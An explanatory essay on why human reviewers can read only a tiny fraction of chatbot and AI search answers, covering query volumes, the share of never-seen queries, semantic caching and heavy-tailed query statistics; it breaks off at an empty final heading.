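# The limits of human review for AI answers when many user queries are new

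## What human review is and how much of the traffic people can read

In human review, a person reads an AI system's answers and judges them against a standard such as accuracy or safety. This is hardest for services that answer questions from the general public. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, is probably the largest of these. Google shows AI-written summaries called AI Overviews above some search results, and also offers a conversational version of search called AI Mode. All of these services run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a passage word by word.

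Companies review AI answers to decide whether a new version is fit for release and to learn how often the current one goes wrong. Outside researchers and regulators also want to know the error rate. People send these services billions of queries a day (usually called "prompts" for a chatbot), and many are new to the service that receives them. At that volume, people cannot read every answer. Discussions of the problem tend to conclude that review therefore reveals little, which is true for some faults but not others.

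### Where people check answers

Much of the organised checking happens before release. A company gives a panel of raters written guidelines and asks them to score the output of a version it may release. Google has run such a panel for its search engine for many years, and its *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) lists the same rating programme among the tests that AI Overviews went through before launch, along with red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad answers. In a typical exercise, as Google describes it, a rater compares results from the current version of Search with results from the proposed version, side by side. According to Google, the ratings serve as a benchmark and do not directly change how Search ranks results. A rating therefore counts for or against a version of the system but does not correct a bad result, and no rater has seen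 the answers that users later receive from that version.

Google also tests changes on live traffic. It shows a new feature on a small percentage of queries and measures whether people click on it or scroll past. Google counted more than 17,000 such experiments in 2019. No reviewer reads the answers in these experiments, so they are not a form of human review, and a confident wrong answer that satisfies the user may do well in them.

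Under a stricter arrangement, a person approves each answer before the user sees it. A bank, for example, might have employees approve replies to customers that a model has drafted. This slows replies and means paying reviewers, which can work for a bank's correspondence but not for a chatbot whose users expect a reply within seconds. Google's description of AI Overviews includes no such step. Instead, automatic systems block content that breaks policy, and others decide whether a query should get an overview at all. For instance, Google has tried to avoid showing overviews for highly sensitive topics and for odd searches on which the web has little good information.

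After release, employees can read exchanges that a user has complained about or a filter has flagged. Google invites feedback on AI Overviews and aims for fixes that help "a broad range of similar searches", so a single complaint can improve many answers that nobody complained about. Flags make good use of reviewers' time by directing them to suspected problems. But they are a poor guide to how common problems are, since a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to report it.

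To learn how common a fault is, a company or an outside auditor has to have people read a random sample of answers. Unlike complaints, a random sample can be used to estimate how common the fault is among all answers, with a margin of error that depends mainly on the sample's size. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, for example, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from between May 2024 and July 2025. They took one message from each, removed personal details by machine and sorted the messages by topic and purpose. Going by the daily counts in the same paper, they sampled something like one in half a million messages.

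No person read any of them. The researchers had language models classify them, expressly to protect users' privacy, and aimed to describe how people use ChatGPT rather than to grade its answers. Their sample also left out users who had opted out of sharing messages for training, users who gave their age as under 18, people not logged in, deleted conversations and banned accounts. These exclusions are sensible for a study of ordinary usage, but they would worry an auditor looking for harm, which may be in a teenager's conversation or a deleted one. Privacy therefore limits human review separately from cost, because some answers stay unread however many reviewers a company can afford.

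### Three kinds of coverage

"How much did people check?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ widely. Reading coverage is the share of all answers that a person has read. Traffic coverage is the share of future traffic whose queries, or kinds of query, are already represented in the reviewed material. Failure coverage is the share of the ways a system fails that review has found.

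Suppose a railway company puts a chatbot on its website and gets 1,000 questions in a week. Five hundred people ask when the last train leaves and 200 ask the fare to the airport. The other 300 questions are all different. Suppose the chatbot has four faults. It quotes last year's airport fare, and on rare questions it sometimes invents a refund rule, swaps the day and month in a date, or says a station has a lift when it doesn't.

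A reviewer reads 20 answers, ten about the last train and ten about the fare. Her reading coverage is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. If next week's questions have the same make-up, 70% of them will be ones she has dealt with, so her traffic coverage is 70%. She has found the wrong fare but none of the other faults, so her failure coverage is 25%.

A colleague who spends the same afternoon on 20 of the one-off questions also has a reading coverage of 2%. His traffic coverage is close to zero if next week's one-off questions differ from this week's. But with some luck he finds three of the four faults: the refund rule, the muddled dates and the missing lift. Even reading all 1,000 answers would not guarantee a failure coverage of 100%, because a tired reader can miss a fault and some faults may need a question that nobody asked that week.

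The example assumes there are four faults, but nobody who runs a real service knows the total, so nobody can calculate failure coverage directly. The figure also depends on how one divides up faults, and it gives an out-of-date fare the same weight as a wheelchair user stranded on a platform. Traffic coverage has a milder version of the same problem, since it depends on when two differently worded questions count as the same kind. Reading coverage is the least informative of the three, but it is the only one that takes just counting, which may be why people quote it so readily.

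### How many answers there are

The most recent official daily count for ChatGPT that seems to be public is from June 2025. Chatterji and colleagues report that users sent 2,627 million messages a day that month, averaged over a week, up from 451 million a year earlier. The count covers only consumer plans, not business or education accounts. OpenAI gave the news site Axios a similar figure that summer, more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, up from 1 billion in December 2024, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count*. Since then the company has mostly published proportions. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a page of usage statistics updated in October 2026, ranks countries and breaks messages down by topic but contains no daily total.

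The number of users has kept climbing, though. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025. In *OpenAI*, an autumn 2026 interview with ChatGPT product lead Adam Fry, Kantrowitz reports 1.2 billion, up from 1 billion two months before. *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), from the Russian trade site Sostav, relays a December Bloomberg report of over 1.2 billion users, up from over 900 million in February. The average user sent about 26 messages a week in July 2025. If that rate still holds, 1.2 billion users send about 4.4 billion messages a day.

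That estimate could be too high or too low. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, which would raise the total, while a large number of new users lowers the average. Fry also said that "search-like" queries on ChatGPT have reached roughly one-fifth of Google's query volume. A fifth of Google's published total would be about 2.7 billion a day, as many as all consumer ChatGPT messages in June 2025. But it is unclear what he was counting. Kantrowitz asked him whether twenty prompts in one conversation count as one search or twenty, and the comparison with Google depends heavily on the answer.

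The standard figure for Google is more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 13.7 billion a day. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Answers Over 5 Trillion Searches Per Year* (2025) traces it to internal Google data from January 2025. Earlier official figures were 1.2 trillion in 2012 and at least 2 trillion from 2016, according to Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* (2025). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since said that query growth over the past year was the fastest in five years, as quoted from the company's October results in Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026). Not every search produces an AI answer, so Google shows fewer than 13.7 billion AI Overviews a day. Google does publish the size of the audience. AI Overviews reach 2.5 billion people a month and AI Mode reaches 1 billion, according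 to Pichai (2026) in *I/O 2026*, his speech at the company's developer conference in May.

In the same speech he said Google's models were processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from roughly 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that. Tokens are the units into which a language model splits text before processing it. A short common word is usually one token, and a long or rare word may be several. Chatterji and colleagues put the average token at roughly three-quarters of an English word, which would make 3.2 quadrillion tokens about 2.4 quadrillion words.

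The answers come to fewer than 2.4 quadrillion words, because the token total also includes what users send, images and sound take up tokens too, and a model that works in many steps may process the same text again at each one. A good part of the traffic comes through outside developers who build on Google's models, not through Google's own public products. These developers accounted for about 19 billion tokens a minute in May, or about a quarter of the monthly total if it includes them, as Pichai's wording suggests. Tokens measure how much the models process, and converting the total into a number of answers would require the average number of tokens per answer, which Pichai did not give.

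### How many reviewers it would take

Companies publish fewer figures on reviewers than on queries. In a November 2020 video, transcribed in Search Engine Roundtable's *Video On Google Search Quality Evaluators/Raters*, Google said it had over 10,000 search quality raters worldwide. By early 2023 the figure cited was "as many as 16,000", about 5,000 of them in the United States, which Search Engine Land's *Google's search quality raters protest for higher pay* attributes to Google. There seems to be no newer public count, and no comparable one for ChatGPT. Teresa Partain, who did similar work for Google's advertising system, said that most people even at Google did not know the raters existed, according to Michigan Public's *Google's ghost workers are demanding to be seen by the tech giant* (2023). Raters spend much of their time on ordinary search results, so 10,000 is a generous guess at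 how many people Google could assign to AI answers.

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each answer and reads for six hours a day gets through 180 answers a day. The two minutes and six hours are assumed round numbers for a task that requires moderate care, not figures from a company's records. If each of ChatGPT's 2.6 billion daily messages in June 2025 received one answer, reading them all would have taken about 14 million reviewers. Ten thousand reviewers would have read 1.8 million answers a day, or 0.07% of the total.

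The assumptions can move a long way without rescuing the idea of reading everything:

| Answers a day | Time per answer | Answers per reviewer per day | Reviewers needed to read all | Share that 10,000 reviewers read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 billion (ChatGPT, June 2025) | 2 minutes | 180 | 14 million | 0.07% |
| 2.6 billion | 30 seconds | 720 | 3.6 million | 0.28% |
| 2.6 billion | 10 minutes | 36 | 72 million | 0.014% |
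| 4.4 billion (estimate, late 2026) | 2 minutes | 180 | 24 million | 0.04% |
| 13.7 billion (if every Google search had an AI answer) | 2 minutes | 180 | 76 million | 0.013% |

Even these figures understate the staff needed. Users write seven days a week, so reviewers who work five would have to number 20 million rather than 14 million. Reviewers would also have to be matched to conversations by language, since OpenAI says over half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English.

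Two minutes may also be too short. A reviewer judging a reply in the middle of a conversation has to read what came before it, and even the software that Chatterji and colleagues used processed some of the preceding messages. Material other than text makes up 7.8% of ChatGPT messages, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. Pichai told investors that Google's AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones and that one in five involves voice, images or documents (Free Press Journal, *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, 2026). Thirty seconds might be enough to review a recipe, but checking a claim about a drug interaction against a reliable source could easily take ten minutes or more.

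At an assumed wage of 15 dollars an hour, a two-minute review of an answer costs 50 cents. A bank may be willing to pay that to have someone check a letter about a mortgage, but the provider of a free chatbot can't pay it billions of times a day. The cost per answer, more than any shortage of people, limits approval before delivery to services that give few answers or valuable ones.

Reviewers could read a small share of the answers. If users and filters together flagged one ChatGPT answer in a thousand, about 14,400 reviewers could read all the flagged answers at June 2025 volumes, spending two minutes on each answer. Google has reported a workforce in that range for search. Reading a random 1% of the traffic would take about 144,000 people. A random sample of 10,000 answers would take 56 reviewers one day.

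People can review even less of the work done by agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, instead of returning one reply. Gemini Spark, which Pichai announced in May 2026, is a personal agent meant to run around the clock, and reviewers would have to read a transcript of everything it did. Suppose one transcript runs to 200,000 tokens, or 150,000 words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need ten hours to read it, or more than a day and a half of work at six hours a day, not counting the time needed to check whether the steps were right.

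Pichai also said that Google's staff were processing more than three trillion tokens a day with its AI developer tools. At the same reading speed, 25 million people would need a full working day to read them. That surely overstates how much text there is to review, because agents often process the same text more than once, but it covers only one company's internal use.

So reviewers need a way to make each reading count for more than one answer. They could review the common queries once and reuse the verdicts when those queries recur. For the railway's chatbot, this would have covered 70% of the work. But a reused verdict may be wrong, because the same query can get different answers. OpenAI updates the models behind ChatGPT from time to time, and a verdict on the old model's answer may not hold for the new one's. Answers also depend on context. In Google's own example, a user asks AI Mode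 to compare cats and dogs and then types "Which one lives longer?" Someone comparing two makes of car could type the same question. Google also warned in 2025 that AI Mode may respond differently to two queries that seem similar but are framed differently.

Reviewers could instead judge the answers as a whole from a random sample, without matching queries. Fifty-six people can read such a sample in a day, but it will probably not include a fault that occurs once in a million answers. Reusing verdicts on common queries can save work only to the extent that queries repeat.

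## Query logs: how many queries have never been seen before

Google seems to be the only large provider that publishes the share of its queries that are new. Since 2013 its figure has been 15% of each day's searches. The figure was higher in June 2007, when Udi Manber, then Google's vice-president of engineering, said in a presentation that Google had never before seen 20 to 25% of the queries it was receiving, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *A Quarter of Google Searches Are Never Seen Before* (2007).

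Google qualified this figure about a week later. *That 25% New Queries Figure?*, by the search journalist Barry Schwartz, reproduced the company's statement, which explained that Google did not keep searches going back to 1998 and could not compute the exact share, so it had given "a ballpark number, based on some reasonable assumptions". Matt Cutts, a Google engineer, added that the estimate was about right over a period of a month or so. If Google had the last month's queries, 20 to 25% of the next day's would be new. The figure was therefore closer to the share of queries not seen in the past month than to the share never seen before.

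The 15% figure goes back to a television interview with John Wiley, the lead designer of Google Search. Google handled 100 billion searches a month at the time, and The Journal's *500 million searches a day are for things Google has never heard* puts the number of new queries at almost 500 million a day. Google repeated the 15% figure in a 2017 announcement, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google reaffirms 15% of searches are new, never been searched before*. At Google's developer conference in 2018, John Mueller and Mariya Moeva of Google said the figure still surprised them (Search Engine Roundtable's *Google*, 2018). When someone asked for a more recent confirmation in August 2020, Danny Sullivan of Google replied, "That stat is still correct" (Search Engine Roundtable, 2020). Google's Twitter account repeated it as a "fun fact" in 2022 (Search Engine Roundtable, 2022).

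Mueller gave the best evidence that Google still recalculates this figure, since most of the other statements could be repeats of an old number. At Google's Search Central Live event in New York on 20 March 2025, he said the share came out at around 15% whenever Google recalculated it, and that he had expected language models to raise it slightly. The wording comes from a reporter's notes in Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search*, but Perficient's *User Needs Drive SERP Evolution* (2025), a separate account of the event, gives the same figure.

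Mueller's remark is weak evidence about AI search, though, because Google launched AI Mode in the United States about two months later, judging by the anniversary post *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* (Mohan, 2026). People type longer queries there, which have more ways to differ from each other, but these can hardly have affected the numbers he had seen. Sullivan repeated the 15% figure in August 2025, according to PPC Land (2025). After a Google event in Milan in June 2026, an attendee posted that 15% of daily searches were "completely net-new", according to Search Engine Roundtable (2026). Neither account mentions a new calculation.

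If 15% of about 13.7 billion daily searches are new, that is just over 2 billion new queries a day, or some 24,000 a second. This is four times the 2013 number, because the share of new queries stayed flat while traffic grew. Reading an AI answer to each new query would take more than 11 million reviewers at two minutes an answer.

### What the 15% leaves open

Google's page on how Search works gives this figure without explanation, and Google does not appear to have published a method or any data for it.

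Counting new queries requires a rule for when two queries are the same. "Cheap flights Rome", "Rome cheap flights" and "cheep flights rome" might count as one query or as three. A letter-by-letter comparison counts every new typing error as a new query, while one that ignores differences in spelling and word order gives a lower share of new queries from the same traffic. Nobody outside Google knows which comparison Google uses, or whether it used the same one in 2007 and 2025.

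The share of new queries also depends on how far back the record goes. Suppose many people search for the rules of curling during each Winter Olympics and hardly anyone does in between. The first of these searches would count as new every four years against a one-month record, but not against a ten-year record. With the same matching method, a longer record can only lower the share of new queries, so the fall from 20–25% in 2007 to 15% in 2013 may reflect a longer record as much as any change in what people asked.

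It is also unclear which searches Google includes. Cutts said in 2007 that the answer depended on whether one counted only web searches or also services such as book and patent search. It is now also unclear whether Google counts searches made with pictures. People make over 20 billion queries a month with Google Lens, which searches from a photograph, according to Think with Google's *How well do you know Google Search?*. That is about 5% of 13.7 billion searches a day. Two people rarely take identical photographs, so if Google counted each photograph as a query, Lens alone could account for a third of the 15%. The figure probably covers only typed queries, but Google hasn't said.

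The other 85% of searches repeat earlier queries, but reviewers have not necessarily judged the answers. If one person typed a query once in 2019 and a second person types it in 2026, the query is no longer new, but it is still extremely rare, and it is very unlikely that a reviewer judged the first answer. Even if reviewers had judged the answer to every past query in Google's record, they would have no judgments to reuse for 15% of today's searches. In practice, reviewers have judged a tiny fraction of those past queries, so their judgments cover far less than 85% of searches unless they chose very common queries.

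### How often queries repeat in other search logs

Other search logs give some idea of how often the common queries come up. Their numbers are easy to misread, because "most queries occur only once" can refer to all searches or only to different queries. The railway's chatbot received 302 different questions, and 300 of them came up once. Those 300 were over 99% of the different questions but only 30% of the traffic. An auditor who wants to know how much traffic a set of verdicts would cover needs the 30% figure.

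Neither percentage measures the same thing as Google's, because a query that occurs once in a log may have been asked before the log began, and one that occurs a thousand times may have been new when it first appeared.

Excite, an early web search engine, received more than ten million queries a day. Joe Kraus, one of its founders, reported in a post quoted by Battelle Media that the average query came up 1.2 times in a day. At that rate, ten million searches would contain about 8.3 million different queries, and the other 1.7 million searches would be repeats. Even if every repeat was of a different query, only about 3.3 million searches would be for queries that came up more than once. So at least 6.7 million searches, or two-thirds, were for queries that came up only once that day.

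Kraus also reported that the ten most popular searches on Excite made up just 3% of the volume. He assigned the other 97% to the "long tail" of rare queries, though it also included common queries that ranked just below the top ten. A reviewer who judged the answers to the ten most popular queries would have covered 3% of Excite's traffic, compared with 70% from two questions on the railway's website.

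Over a longer period, more queries can repeat. Mueller, who later presented Google's 15% figure, counted the queries in three months of search records that AOL released in 2006. He found that 59% of queries were unique, 17% occurred twice and 8% occurred three times, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Comparing AOL's Search Data to Google's Estimate of Unique Queries* (2007).

It is unclear from that summary whether his percentages are of searches or of different queries. If he counted different queries, the remaining 16% occurred at least four times each, and one-off queries made up no more than a third of the traffic. If he counted searches, one-off queries were 59% of the traffic and at least four-fifths of all different queries. A query may also have been counted as repeated when a user only clicked through to the next page of results. The records were limited too, and a query that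 appears once in a small log may appear many times in a full one.

*Heads and Tails* (Downey, Dumais and Horvitz, 2007) describes a large fraction of web queries as very infrequent. Cache hit rates are another measure of how often queries repeat. A search engine's cache stores recent results to reuse when someone repeats a query, and its hit rate is the share of queries for which it already holds a result. *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier studies of search engines with hit rates of 29 to 43%, and later work that approached 50%.

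These cache hit rates are well below 85%, but they do not contradict Google's figure. A cache has limited space and discards outdated results, so it can miss a query that appears in Google's records. Much like a cache, reviewers have limited capacity, and their verdicts expire when the model changes, so the cache hit rate is probably a better guide than Google's figure to how often a human verdict could be reused.

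### Repetition in chatbot logs

Applying Google's 15% figure to chatbots would be a mistake, because a search is usually a few words long, while a chatbot prompt may include a whole pasted letter or depend on ten earlier messages. No large chatbot provider appears to have published the share of its prompts that are new, including OpenAI for ChatGPT. Google has not given a figure for AI Mode.

The closest thing to a published figure for the share of new prompts comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit a prompt, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *How Many User Prompts are New?* (Dunlap, Lu and colleagues, April 2025) examined 355,575 of these comparisons from May to December 2024. It scored each prompt's similarity to earlier ones, with a threshold of 0.7 for counting two prompts as the same. The share of new prompts starts at 100%, since the first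 prompt has nothing to match, and falls as the record grows. According to Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, it settled at around 70 to 80%.

Arena's share of new prompts is several times Google's share of new queries, but the two numbers are not comparable. The Arena record covered eight months and much less traffic, which raises the share of new prompts, but it also counted similar prompts as repeats, which lowers it. Arena's visitors are also unusual. Many of the duplicates were greetings, standard prompts for testing models, or the same user asking the same thing several times in a row. Few of these duplicates would help a reviewer who wants to reuse a verdict on a medical or legal answer.

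Researchers have also counted repeats in two public collections of chatbot conversations, usually to remove them. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations that about 210,000 people had with a free chatbot service between April and August 2023. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) removes from the collection's 777,000 English conversations those whose first message appears more than three times word for word and those that follow an obvious template, which leaves 295,000. One message, "Write a single dot and wait for my prompt", appears almost 1,000 times.

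The filter was meant to remove prompts that programs had probably sent, so the 62% figure does not show how often users repeat prompts. A few scripts that send the same prompt all night can make a service's traffic look far more repetitive than its users' prompts are.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in WildChat, a collection that researchers gathered by giving people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to share their conversations. Its later edition, *WildChat-4.8M*, has about 3.2 million conversations after the removal of toxic ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that removing exact duplicates cut about 331,000 of these, or 10%. A later step removed conversations that shared frequent seven-word sequences, which reduced the remaining English conversations by more than three-quarters, from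 1,016,665 to 247,830.

The paper interprets this as a sign that people often repeat queries. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) has a more convincing explanation. It traces huge spikes late in the collection period to software that sent large numbers of prompts with identical templates, for tasks such as translation or picking out names in a text. It excludes all data from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of these prompts. The earlier edition of WildChat had the same problem on a smaller scale. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that a single template accounts for 81,196 conversations.

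Duplicate counts can also overstate how much queries repeat. Suppose a program sends "Translate the following paragraph into French" 80,000 times, with a different paragraph each time. A filter that looks for shared word sequences may treat these as one prompt and 79,999 near-copies. But a reviewer would have 80,000 different translations to check, any of which could contain its own mistake.

### Old requests in new words

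A new query can also be an old request in different words. If most new queries are of this kind, reviewers can reuse far more verdicts than the counts of exact repeats suggest. Manber described an early version of this idea in his 2007 talk. Schwartz reports in *Google* that Manber announced a feature that would answer "How much does it cost for an exhaust system" with results for "cost of an exhaust system", which is plainly the same request. The match is more doubtful in another of his examples, where someone who typed "Fedora 5 losing network connections" (Fedora is a version of the Linux operating system) would get results for "fedora 5 network configuration". Those results might help, but a connection can fail for reasons unrelated to how the user configured it.

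Chatbot traffic is quite concentrated in a few broad topics. *How People Use ChatGPT* sorts messages into 24 topics and combines these into six larger groups. Three of the groups, covering practical guidance, writing and the search for information, account for nearly 80% of messages. In the newsletter forklightning, one of the paper's co-authors calls the classification "an art rather than a science", partly because no two messages are alike. Tutoring, for example, makes up 10.2% of messages and includes both a child's question about fractions and a graduate student's about thermodynamics. An auditor can use topics to make sure a sample includes messages of every kind, but a correct answer about fractions is not evidence that the chatbot answers questions about thermodynamics correctly.

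Some requests are the same but produce new answers because the text supplied with them differs. Editing or criticising users' text makes up 10.6% of ChatGPT messages, and translation another 4.5%. A reviewer who has checked one edited cover letter knows what sort of mistakes to look for in the next one, but still has to read it.

Semantic caches are a stricter test of how many queries repeat in substance. A semantic cache reuses a chatbot's earlier answer when a new prompt resembles an old one closely enough. Software turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software compares the new prompt's embedding with the stored ones. If the best match scores above a set threshold, the user receives the stored answer and the model does not run. Operators want many of these hits because each one saves money. *MemBoost* (2026)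 makes the usual argument for such caches, that many requests concentrate on a small set of recurring intentions.

Reported hit rates range widely. Portkey, a company that offers semantic caching, claims about 20% overall, and 18 to 60% for systems that look up documents before they answer, as *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* relates. A breakdown by type of request is more informative than an average. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) gives one for what it describes as a production system:

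| Type of request | Share of traffic | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 35% | 55% |
| Documentation for programmers | 25% | 45% |
| Conversational chat | 15% | 12% |
| Financial data | 10% | 8% |
| Legal queries | 8% | 10% |
| Medical queries | 4% | 6% |
| Specialised domains | 3% | 7% |

Together, these rates imply that the cache could answer about 34% of all requests, but nearly all of its hits come from programming. The average hit rate for everything else is just under 10%. Computer programming makes up only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, so 34% would probably be much too high for ChatGPT. The rates also depend on how long a cache keeps its answers and how close a match it requires. Even so, the pattern is a problem for reusing human verdicts, because medical, legal and financial requests seldom match an earlier one, and wrong answers to them can do serious harm.

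Many of the matches that do occur come from people repeating their own queries. *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* cites a study which found that 31% of a user's queries resembled an earlier query by the same user. *ContextCache* (2025) cites what is probably the same finding more loosely, as 31% of ChatGPT interactions containing similar queries, which readers could easily take to mean that different users ask similar things.

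Repeats within a single conversation also inflate hit rates. *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (2026) tested several caches on two sets of dialogues. With the ContextCache method and room for up to 1,000 entries, recent turns of the same conversation supplied 59 to 94% of the hits on one set and 39 to 91% on the other. A person who rephrases a question because the first answer was unsatisfactory raises the hit rate, even though a reviewer's verdict on someone else's conversation would not have covered that question.

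Matching by similarity also makes mistakes. *TweakLLM* (2025) tests a conventional semantic cache on pairs of similar questions from Quora. At a threshold of 0.70, about 10% of hits returned an answer that did not properly address the user's question. A higher threshold makes such errors rarer but finds fewer matches. The paper concludes that, in practice, only near-exact matches and prompts built on a shared template are safe to answer from the store. It proposes having a small model rewrite the stored answer to suit the new question. The result may well serve the user, but it is a new answer that no reviewer has read.

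Very small differences in wording can decide whether two requests are the same. "Flights from Rome to Oslo" and "flights from Oslo to Rome" contain the same five words but ask for opposite trips. When Google introduced BERT, a language model that helps its search engine interpret queries, it said that prepositions such as "for" and "to" can matter a great deal to the meaning, particularly in longer, more conversational queries. People write longer, more conversational sentences to chatbots than to search engines, so a program that matches chatbot queries has more such words to misinterpret.

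An auditor who reused verdicts in this way would carry over the cache's matching errors. Suppose she attaches old verdicts to 1,000 new answers and 10% of the matches are wrong. About 100 answers then have a verdict that belongs to a different question. Some of those verdicts will still be right, since most answers may be good. But if she is looking for a fault that affects one answer in a hundred, only about ten of the 1,000 answers have it, compared with about 100 mismatched verdicts. Even when the questions match, the old verdict may not fit the new answer. Google warns that AI Mode may respond differently to similar queries, so two people can ask for the same thing in slightly different words and only one of them gets a good answer.

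## Why new queries keep arriving: the mathematics of heavy tails

A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000^20 prompts of exactly 20 words, which is a 1 followed by 80 zeros. If people sent as many prompts a day as ChatGPT received in June 2025 and never repeated one, they would need about 10^68 years to send them all.

The existence of 10^80 possible prompts proves very little about whether people can review a chatbot properly, because nearly all of them are gibberish, such as "kettle seven although of the", that nobody will ever send. The railway's chatbot accepts the same prompts, yet two questions made up 70% of its traffic. A reviewer needs to know how likely the next query is to be a common one, a rare one or one that nobody has sent before.

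### Zipf's law and Heaps' law

Suppose someone ranks all queries by how often people send them, with the most common at rank 1. Zipf's law, which linguists know from word counts, gives the probability that the next query is the one at rank r:

p(r) = C / r^a

Here C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the exponent a sets how fast they fall. With a = 1.1, the tenth most common query is about 13 times rarer than the most common one, and the thousandth is about 2,000 times rarer. *Locality in Search Engine Queries and Its Implications for Caching* (Xie and O'Hallaron, 2002) found that query frequencies followed a Zipf distribution in both search logs it studied.

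A distribution like this is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare queries together make up a large share of the traffic. With a = 1.1 and an endless list of queries, those ranked below the millionth account for about 24% of traffic, although even the most common of them comes up only about once in 42 million queries.

Heaps' law describes how many different queries a log contains. In a log of N queries, the number of different ones is roughly

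D(N) = K × N^b

where K is a constant and b is between 0 and 1. Zipf's law leads to Heaps' law, with b = 1/a when a is greater than 1. To see why, note that a query with probability p should come up about p × N times in a log of N queries. The log will therefore probably contain the queries whose probability is above 1/N. Under Zipf's law these are the queries ranked above (C × N)^(1/a), so their number grows in proportion to N^(1/a).

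This shortcut ignores the rarer queries that appear by chance. In *A Simple Derivation of the Heap's Law from the Generalized Zipf's Law*, Boytsov (2017) includes them by adding up every query's probability of appearing at least once, and he gets the same exponent. His proof assumes independent draws from an infinite list, which he concedes is not very realistic.

The probability that the next query is new is the slope of D(N):

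share of new queries ≈ b × K × N^(b − 1)

Since b is below 1, the share falls as the log grows, but it can fall very slowly. With a = 1.1, b is about 0.91 and the share shrinks in proportion to N^(−0.09). Ten times more history cuts it by only about 19%, and halving it takes about 2,000 times more. A company with ten years of records and constant traffic would have to wait some 20,000 years. The result depends heavily on the exponent:

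| Exponent a | Exponent b | Cut in the share of new queries from ten times more history | History needed to halve the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.95 | 10% | 2.1 million times more |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 19% | 2,048 times more |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 32% | 64 times more |
| 1.6 | 0.63 | 58% | 6 times more |
| 2 | 0.50 | 68% | 4 times more |

These figures are approximations. *Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law* (Lü, Zhang and Zhou, 2010) shows that b = 1/a is exact only for infinitely large systems, and that the error is largest when a is close to 1. Under the paper's more exact formula, the share of new queries falls by about 23% instead of 19% when a log with a = 1.1 grows from 30 million to 300 million queries. The paper also covers exponents below 1, for which b = 1 and the share of new queries does not fall. Such exponents can hold only over a limited range of ranks, because the probabilities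 on an endless list would add up to infinity.

Long extrapolations are also risky because Heaps' law may not hold over the whole range. According to *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024), the law typically holds for words over a few orders of magnitude, then vocabulary growth slows as writers run short of unused words. Queries are much harder to exhaust because they combine words, but going from a log of millions of queries to Google's trillions is a jump of about six orders of magnitude.

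### Estimating the share of new queries from a sample

An auditor can estimate the share of new queries without knowing the exponent. The missing mass is the probability that the next query is one not yet seen. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of queries that occur exactly once in a sample, divided by the sample size. If 600,000 queries in a sample of a million occur exactly once, the next query has roughly a 60% chance of being new.

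A prompt picked at random from the million has a 60% chance of not appearing among the other 999,999, because 600,000 of the million occur only once. The estimate works because the next prompt to arrive is in almost the same position, as another random draw compared with a record of about a million.

According to McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, Alan Turing developed the method while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War. Part of the key was a three-letter sequence that the operator picked from a book listing all such sequences in random order. Operators tended to pick entries that someone had already used, such as one at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current entry had come up before. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953.

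The estimate is very accurate if its assumptions hold. McAllester and Schapire prove that its bias, or average error in one direction, is at most 1 divided by the sample size. They also give an upper limit on the missing mass that holds for any distribution. For the million prompts, this limit is about 0.609, with 95% confidence. Their guarantee in both directions is much looser, about 0.105 either way, but it allows for the worst case and is not a good guide to the typical error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error is at most about 0.617 divided by the sample size, so the typical error is less than 0.001 for a million prompts and less than 0.01 for 10,000.

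A small sample is therefore enough to estimate how likely the next prompt is to be missing from that sample. But an auditor who draws 10,000 prompts can't tell from them how likely the next one is to be new to the company, whose records go back years.

A small error can also be large relative to the missing mass. Suppose the true missing mass is one in a million and the sample contains no one-off queries. The estimate of zero is off by only one in a million, but at 2.6 billion prompts a day that amounts to 2,600 new ones. No estimator avoids this problem for every possible distribution, according to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), so avoiding it requires some assumption about the distribution.

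The bigger problem in practice is that Good–Turing assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, and people's queries are not independent. If every user sent each prompt twice in a row, no prompt would occur exactly once and the estimate would be zero, even if no two users ever asked the same thing. Something similar happens in Arena's data, where many repeats come from one user resubmitting a prompt. Keeping only one copy of each prompt per user, or sampling users first and then one prompt from each, removes most of the distortion.

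### What the search logs imply

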